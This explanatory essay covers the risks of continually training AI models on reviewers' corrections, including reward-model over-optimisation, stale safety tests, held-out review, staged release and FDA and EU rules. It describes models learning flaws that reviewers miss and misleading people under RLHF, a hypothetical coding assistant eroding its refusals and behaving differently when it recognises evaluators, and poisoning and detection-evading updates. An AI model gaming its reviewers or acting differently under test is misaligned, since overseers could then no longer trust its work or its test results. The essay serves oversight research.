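Companies also use review to decide how far to trust an agent. If reviewers find fewer flaws in its work each month, the company may give it riskier tasks or check less of what it does. The number of flaws they find is a fair guide when the model is frozen, because its mistakes don't depend on what the reviewers notice. Once the developer trains the model on their corrections, a falling number may mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or that it makes more of the kind these reviewers miss. OpenAI had this problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which it tested partly on the same user ratings it had trained the model to earn.

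Training on reviewers' reactions can remove the flaws they notice, but it leaves or even rewards the ones they miss, such as symptoms omitted from clinical notes they approved. Suppose reviewers always object when a coding agent calls an old payment function directly, but rarely open the shared helper files. The agent can avoid objections by using the new function or by calling the old one from a helper file, and the training encourages both equally.

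### Fewer reported flaws, more harm

Suppose every 100 pieces of an agent's work contain 8 visible flaws and 2 hidden ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the visible flaws and 40% of the hidden ones, so they flag 8 flaws (7.2 visible and 0.8 hidden) and miss 2. The developer then trains the agent on their corrections, which cuts the visible flaws to 1. Whether this helps depends on what happens to the hidden flaws.

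| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| After training, hidden flaws unchanged | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| After training, hidden flaws doubled | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the hidden flaws stay at 2, training reduces the number of flaws that get past review, because reviewers used to miss some of the visible ones too. But the count of flagged flaws exaggerates the improvement, since it falls by 79% while missed flaws fall by only 35%. If the hidden flaws double, flagged flaws still fall by more than two thirds, yet 25% more flaws get past review than before training. Missed flaws return to their pre-training level at just over 3 hidden flaws.

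In the last case, the reviewers are as careful as before, but they catch half of all flaws instead of four fifths because most of the remaining flaws are the kind they are bad at catching.

The reviewers' catch rates could change as well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval made models' errors harder for people to spot. If the reviewers in the example came to catch only 20% of 4 hidden flaws, they would flag 1.7 flaws in total and miss 3.3. They also flag 1.7 when the hidden flaws stay at 2 and training has helped, so the company can't tell from the count which case it is in.

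### The over-optimisation curve

Having people judge every answer a model produces during training is too slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict people's judgements and score the answers instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is optimized too heavily for those scores.

Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They called the large model's score the gold reward and a smaller model's score the proxy reward. They then trained a language model to earn a high proxy reward and tracked both scores. Both rose at first, but eventually the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This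 is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The gain in gold reward, R, followed a fairly simple curve:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, so it measures how much training has changed the model's answers. The constant α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how badly the proxy misleads as d grows.

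The researchers found an even simpler curve for a method that leaves the weights alone, in which the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one:

R = d(α − βd)

With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls back to its starting value when d is 10. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would think the answers were improving the whole time.

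The decline probably happens because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and then has to score unusual ones. If longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep preferring longer answers well past the length anyone wants. More data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance, and a single team of reviewers might need a long time to produce that many.

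In this experiment the gold reward was correct by definition, but real reviewers make mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and that the experiment's results don't cover this. Having reviewers check new answers can reveal that a reward model no longer matches their judgement, but not the flaws that the reviewers themselves overlook.

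### Does fresh feedback prevent the decline?

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that much the same curve fits models trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

Regular fresh feedback helps. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using another copy of the same model as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert. The scores the expert gave the stories rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even at its best, this training achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores.

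The researchers then updated the grader every few hundred steps with the expert's written comments on the latest stories. This achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert reviews. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores did much worse, and over-optimisation set in within 200 steps in every round. So besides teaching the model, a reviewer's explanation may make the automatic grader harder to fool.

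Over-optimisation was hard to reverse, so in some experiments Ye and Benton paused every 50 steps to get 100 fresh expert scores, and updated the grader if the scores had dropped.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) followed much smaller models through four rounds of feedback and training. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but the gains faded after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original model was most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This is a bad sign for online training channels, which normally continue from the latest version.

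Fresh data can also make a poor reward model worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses what happens when developers keep retraining a reward model on the output of the language model it scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model produces more of them. Those answers then make up more of the reward model's next training set, which can reinforce the error. The researchers call this alignment collapse. In their small-scale experiments, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They could prevent it by penalising the language model for its influence on the reward model, though the largest model they mention testing had only about a billion weights.

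The amount of feedback also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows. If K is the smaller of the two, the developer could gain more by letting the model change further. If log M is smaller, further change brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

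The logarithm greatly limits the value of extra feedback. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The researchers tested the formula over that range, using a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the gain clearly grew far more slowly than the amount of data.

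### Why safety tests go out of date

Developers also test models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone write malware. The results become less reliable as the model changes after testing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some of those users are security researchers who discuss software vulnerabilities for good reasons. CodeBot may therefore end up with more knowledge of attacks than it had when the evaluators measured its abilities.

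CodeBot may also become less willing to refuse. When it turns down a request, some users reply that they are security professionals and need the answer for their work, and many of them are telling the truth. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object have a legitimate reason. If CodeBot learns from whether users are satisfied, it learns to give in when they object, even if nobody attacks the model, and the other five get what they want too.

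More frequent testing would help, but the model might also learn from the tests. It could come to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more carefully than it answers ordinary users. The conflict between teaching the model and examining it would then affect safety tests too, unless the developer keeps the test conversations out of the training data.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each new version refuses harmful requests 0.1 percentage points less often than the one before, a difference too small for most tests to detect. A developer who releases a version every five hours, as Cursor can, would release 144 in a 30-day month, and the refusal rate would fall by about 14 percentage points. Comparing each version only with its predecessor might never reveal the decline.

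When a developer freezes a model before release, training it to refuse harmful requests can be the last change to its weights. If the model keeps training online, later updates based on what users reward can overwrite that safety training. Leaving dangerous information out of the original training data also becomes less useful, because the model may later learn it from users in pieces that each look harmless.

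These are predictions about how such a system could go wrong, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doesn't measure how quickly a test result goes out of date. But *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a 2025 research conference, warns that many existing methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change.

Testing each version before release, as Cursor does, makes the problem more manageable, but the tests have to be quick. If a thorough safety evaluation takes a week, a version in service for five hours will be replaced long before the results arrive.

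### Withholding corrections has a cost too

A developer could avoid the conflict by never training on reviewers' corrections. Review would then be a better test of the model, but the model would keep making known mistakes. In the worked example, reviewers miss 2.0 flaws per 100 pieces without training and 1.3 if training removes visible flaws without adding hidden ones. Over 10,000 pieces, refusing to train would let 70 more flaws through. If some of those are security holes, the developer has exposed its customers to them to keep its measurements reliable.

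The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains what a developer gains by not training on a test. Suppose a developer can train 100 models, but only 10 of them would be aligned, meaning they would behave as intended. A test passes 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 others. If the developer uses the test only at the end and picks a model that passes, the chance that it is aligned is 9 in 18, or 50%.

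Suppose the developer trains every model to pass the test. If training can easily make a failing model pass without fixing the underlying problem, all 100 may pass while still only 10 are aligned, and the test would no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

The essay compares this to offering a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence without telling them why, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so people who don't speak French can look up the translation before reaching him.

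A weak test still doesn't achieve much. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Throwing away models that fail is also expensive. Only 18 of the 100 models in the example pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that essay, argues that training on a test can be worthwhile even if it ruins the test. If saving the test for the end would give a 50% share of aligned models, a developer would do better to train on it if that raised the share from 10% to 60%, but worse if the share rose only to 30%. The choice depends on whether training improves the model by more than it weakens the test, which a developer has no good way to find out after ruining its only test.

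### Keeping some review for measurement

A developer can train a model on most corrections and keep the rest for held-out review, which is used only to measure the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with held-out human judgements because a high score from a reward model isn't enough. Someone still fixes the flaws that held-out reviewers find, so the customer gets the corrected work.

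Holding out some feedback should only slightly reduce how much the model improves. According to the formula from Aouad and colleagues, a developer with 300,000 comparisons who sets aside a tenth of them loses only about 0.4% of the achievable gain. This works for general lessons that appear in many corrections, but if only one reviewer has ever mentioned the retired payment function, holding out that comment loses the whole lesson.

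Keeping some reviewers' feedback out of training isn't enough if those reviewers have the same blind spots as everyone else. In the worked example, they too would report that flaws had fallen from 8.0 to 2.5 and miss the same hidden ones. They need more time, better tools or different expertise. They should also examine work that ordinary reviewers have already approved, since that work contains the missed flaws.

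Suppose a careful team finds 90% of the flaws that ordinary reviewers miss. Before training, the team finds 1.8 per 100 pieces. After training, it finds about 1.2 if the hidden flaws stayed the same and about 2.3 if they doubled, so its count moves in the right direction. The team can also distinguish the two cases in which ordinary reviewers flagged 1.7 flaws, because it finds 1.2 in one and 3.0 in the other.

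Because such flaws are rare, the team would have to examine roughly 8,000 pieces of work from each version to be reasonably confident that the rate had risen from 1.8 to 2.3. Detecting a rise to 3.0 would take about 1,400 from each. Few companies could do this every month, let alone every five hours, so held-out review is better at catching large declines than small ones.

A check can also get worse even when the model isn't trained on it directly. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes experiments in which training a model against one automated check sometimes made another check worse at recognising cheating. The effect was inconsistent, and the experiments used one small model and one set of programming tasks. Still, they suggest that a developer should test whether the review it keeps out of training works, for instance by adding known flaws to the sample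 and counting how many the reviewers find.

A developer who checks the held-out results several times during training can catch a decline before it becomes hard to reverse. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until those results improve, the results become a target, even though no held-out correction enters the training data.

Held-out reviewers sometimes find a flaw too dangerous to leave in the model. The developer can move that result into the training data, stop using it for measurement, and collect new reviews to replace it. Ye and Benton reused their expert scores in a similar way, first to check for over-optimisation and later to improve the grader. The new reviews have to cover more than the flaw that training targeted, because the developer also needs to know whether the model now makes a different mistake.

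## What controls would make it safer to train on corrections?

Held-out review can show that training has made a model worse, but only afterwards. A developer can also control which corrections it trains on and how quickly it releases each new version. Suppose the company with the retired payment function lets a developer train a shared coding model on its reviewers' comments. Monday's comment could go through a series of checks.

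### From Monday's comment to a new version

The developer first confirms that it may use the comment. Standard business terms usually forbid training on a customer's code without permission, so the company has to opt in. But the company can only consent for itself, and it may have no right to share a comment that also describes a bank's system.

Software then removes confidential details. If it replaces the company's name and both function names with placeholders, little remains except "this function is retired, use its replacement". A shared model can't learn from this which function to avoid, but it can learn to look for a retirement notice before calling old code. The software will find most names and passwords, but it could easily miss a security hole described in ordinary words.

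The developer also records the reviewer's account, the date, the version of the model that wrote the code, and every training batch that includes the comment. If someone has stolen the account, the developer can withdraw its comments and find the model versions that trained on them. The date matters because the company may bring the function back. Even a complete record can't show whether the reviewer was right.

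The developer next checks whether the correction is grounded, as in the filter for clinicians' edits. If nothing in the agent's context showed that the function was retired, the comment belongs in the company's written memory. Once the memory contains a note about the function, the developer can use later comments on the same mistake to train the model to follow such notes. This check prevents the model from learning to guess, but a grounded correction can still be wrong.

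A lesson may also be correct for one project and harmful elsewhere. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to test this for written memories. In one experiment, an agent worked through 40 database tasks, and the structure of the database changed after the 20th. The researchers froze the agent's memory after the 30th task, then compared its results on the last ten tasks when it had the full memory and when a single entry was removed. They repeated each comparison five times.

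A developer could test Monday's lesson in the same way, by giving it to the model as text before paying to train on it. Running ten tasks five times each with the lesson and five times each without it would take 100 runs. If the lesson helps only with one company's code, the developer should keep it out of the shared weights. The test can't show whether the lesson will still be right after the next change to the code.

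A cap on each person's comments limits what one liar can do and keeps one busy reviewer's taste from becoming everybody's default. Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker used 200 poisoned examples, which would take 20 accounts if each could contribute ten comments per batch. But a determined group could open 20 accounts, and the cap does nothing about a mistake that hundreds of honest reviewers share. The cap also gets weaker as batches become more frequent. With a batch every five hours, one account could contribute 1,440 comments in 30 days, so the cap should apply to a fixed period of time instead of to each batch.

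The developer then trains a new version on the whole batch while the old one stays in service. The delay gives staff time to notice a sudden flood of hostile comments. They won't catch every harmful combination of data, because clean data can activate poisoned data that looked harmless on its own.

### Testing and releasing the new version

The new version has to pass tests on cases that the developer kept out of training. For Monday's lesson, some cases should contain a retired function with a different name, and others should contain an old function that is still in use. A model that has only learned to avoid old code would fail the second kind.

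In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends comparing each new version of an AI medical device with both the original and the version just before it. Only the comparison with the original is likely to show a slow decline in performance.

*ScienceClaw* (2026) sets a stricter rule for updates to an agent's stored program. A new version must score higher than the current one, and it must not break a hard rule in any test where the current version obeyed it. The researchers prove that only a limited number of updates can pass a fixed set of tests. For example, if the main score is the number of tasks solved out of 100, it can rise at most 100 times. The developer eventually needs new tests, and would need them anyway because repeatedly using the same tests to choose versions turns those tests into targets.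 No set of tests covers a flaw that nobody thought of, as OpenAI found with flattery.

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends releasing updates in stages. In a shadow release, the new version processes real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version.

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first can catch common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a service has a million users and a new version would seriously harm one in 10,000 of them. A full release would harm about 100 people, while a release to 1% of users would harm about one. But there is a 37% chance that the smaller release would harm nobody, and the developer would then see no reason to stop.

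If a fault gets through, the developer can roll back to an earlier version of the model. This works best if the developer decides in advance what would trigger a rollback, so that staff don't have to argue about it during an emergency. Rolling back doesn't repair code that the faulty version wrote or retrieve a secret that it revealed. The developer also has to remove any bad corrections from the dataset before training again.

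### How speed changes the risk

Some harm takes time to appear. A call to the retired payment function may cause no visible trouble until customers check their monthly statements. If a harm takes 30 days to appear, a developer who ships a version every five hours can release 144 versions before seeing any evidence of the harm. A developer who ships weekly would release about four, and one who ships monthly would release one.

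The developer then has to find the version that introduced the fault. It can test a version from the middle of the range, rule out half the versions based on the result, and repeat. This takes at most eight tests for 144 versions, provided the developer has kept them all. If the only test is to wait 30 days for the harm to appear, eight tests in a row would take about eight months.

Frequent releases also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly fails one sound version in 20, a developer that releases a version every five hours gets about seven false alarms a month, and staff may start to ignore alarms.

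The one real advantage of small, frequent updates is that they help with obvious faults. If users notice a fault within the hour, the developer has only a few recent changes to examine and loses only five hours of learning by undoing them. A monthly batch contains many more changes, so its faults may be harder to trace. But frequent updates worsen faults that take longer to notice.

| | Live updates | Periodic batches | Updates for one customer |
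|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lesson | Hours | Weeks or months | Depends on the schedule |
| Time to test a version | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks | Depends on the schedule |
| Who gets a bad lesson | Potentially every user | Potentially every user, but staged release is easier | That customer |
| Suitable for the payment rule? | No, other companies may use a function with the same name | No, for the same reason | Yes |

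Periodic batches look safer for lessons that suit everyone. Updates for one customer suit the payment rule better, but a developer with 1,000 such customers must test 1,000 models, and each customer supplies only a few test cases.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests stricter release rules for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. By that standard, an agent that can change payment code should get slow, strict releases.

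### Can developers limit drift?

Even with careful releases, a safety certificate for one version doesn't cover later versions, as *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several responses, none of which it considers fully developed. One is a drift limit, which would require a model in service to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version. If it moved too far, evaluators would have to retest it.

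Developers could measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they already use as a penalty during training. But they usually average it over many answers, so a limit on the average could miss a rare, dangerous change. Suppose one update makes every answer slightly more formal, adding 0.05 to the divergence for each. Another update changes only one answer in 10,000, but that change makes the model reveal a password and adds 10. The second update's average is 0.001, a fiftieth of the first's, though it is far more dangerous.

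Developers also need to measure how much the model has changed since the tested version, not just since the previous one. *ScienceClaw* addresses a similar problem with running costs. If each update could raise them by 10%, eight updates could more than double them, so it sets an absolute ceiling as well as a limit on each increase.

The Initiative also proposes a detailed log of what the model learned in service, so that investigators can trace how its behaviour changed. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) tests a similar idea on agents' skills, which are stored written instructions for particular kinds of work. It measures how each update to these skills changes an agent's tendency to seek data. The researchers validated the method only for that trait, on 63 public skills, and they warn that an attacker could use it to design updates that escape detection. Changes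 to a model's weights would be harder to log usefully.

The Initiative also proposes separating the stable parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Versions of this have been tested more. Li and colleagues' two models improved with their main weights frozen, but many of Kongsilp's small agents collapsed with the same setup. Freezing the main weights makes the original model easy to recover, but the model can still behave badly when the learned parts are added.

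After each batch of corrections, developers could also repeat the model's character training, which teaches it values and a manner of behaving. In related experiments, a few good examples realigned Wang and colleagues' model, but safety training improved the test scores of Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot without making it safe. Repeated character training could therefore hide a problem instead of fixing it.

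A more ambitious idea is to examine the model's internal features. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that if researchers knew which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking its features through training.

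### A trial with hospital data

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a system that decides whether to release updates to medical AI. The system approves each new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm sounds if the version already in use seems to be failing.

They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over 11 rounds of training and testing. The first six used ordinary data from one hospital, and the system approved every version. The researchers then arranged harder cases:

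| What they changed | Sepsis cases detected | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Added data from another hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval |
| Contaminated the training data with records from another hospital | 70.2% | Review by clinicians |
| Added 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | Approval, with an alarm about the version in service |
| Added 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Rejection, with an alarm about the version in service |

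The second case shows the value of a fixed reference. The new version was above the 66% minimum, but it detected 2.1 percentage points fewer cases than the first version, a larger drop than the system allowed. The third case is less reassuring about poisoning, because the system approved a version that had trained on 100 distorted records. They were too few among 20,994 to spoil the test results.

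These cases show that the software followed its rules, but they don't show that it would catch unplanned faults. In a more realistic test, Afdideh and colleagues checked whether it could detect when patients came from a different hospital. It detected every switch in batches of at least 500 patients and raised no false alarms. But it checks only for changes in patients' data, so it could miss a change in which illness the same symptoms indicate. The sepsis model was also a conventional classifier, much simpler than a language model that learns from comments.

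### What the law allows

Medical regulators have dealt with software that changes for longer than most regulators have. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a device and a set of future changes to it at the same time. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

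The FDA's 2024 guidance, reissued in August 2025, covers both automatic and manual changes to software, as well as updates for a single hospital or patient. The FDA asks manufacturers how often they expect to make changes, how they will prevent people from tampering with the data, and whether they have criteria for a rollback. Manufacturers should keep test data separate from training data, and commit to recording any change that fails its tests and not releasing it. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

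One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software lets the manufacturer retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects real emergencies about as well as the original. After retraining, the software can unexpectedly predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't claim this new ability under the plan, because the plan doesn't specify how to test such predictions, so it must apply to the FDA again.

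Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. After batch training, the updated version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on a locked test set of patients who did not appear in the training data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Most AI devices on the market still don't learn while in use, according to Afdideh and colleagues.

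Generative AI is harder to fit into this system. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate it in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a device's design, while a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA paper suggests repeating tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. It also considers accepting more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more closely afterwards, which Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do in practice.

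The EU's AI Act directly addresses learning after release, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A model could create such a loop by training on code that reviewers had approved, including flaws they missed.

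Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning can change without a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) if its developer planned and documented the changes at the original assessment. This resembles the American plan, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU has no equivalent procedure for authorising such a plan. It is also unclear which other changes are substantial enough to require a new assessment. The Act relies on monitoring after release to find risks in systems that keep learning, according to its recitals in the online AI Act Explorer.

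These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even then, an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, and it isn't a medical device, so neither set of rules would govern how a developer trains on Monday's comment.

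*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, describes wider gaps in oversight. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A model below that threshold could gain dangerous abilities in use without anyone reclassifying it, and an audit before release would miss them.

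Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to prevent racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent may not have known how to detect the change, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. Regulators could continuously monitor each customer's version, but this would raise privacy concerns.

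### Reporting a flaw for testing

A user can help a developer fix a flaw without supplying a correction to train on. A useful report includes the model's version, the request, the answer and what was wrong with it, along with permission to use the report only for testing. A thumbs-down is less suitable because some providers may train on the whole conversation.

The company in the example wouldn't have to share its payment code. A programmer could build a small made-up project with two functions, mark one as retired in the instructions, and show that the agent still calls that one. The developer can run this test several times, since a model's answers vary, and write more cases with different names and kinds of code. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends adding failures like this to the tests that every later version must pass.

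A developer that wants to fix the habit through training can write separate examples and keep the reported case out of them. It can then test the next version on that case to see whether the fix works on code the model hasn't trained on. A false report is also less dangerous than a false correction, because staff have to reproduce the flaw before they act on it.

Reports work best for flaws that someone can point to. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI medical devices, which found the FDA's reporting system insufficient for judging whether such devices were safe and effective. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so nobody can report it through that system. Reports could also miss a coding agent that calls retired functions slightly more often each month, because no single mistake would look unusual. To detect the change, the developer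 would have to run the reported cases many times on every version and compare the failure rates.
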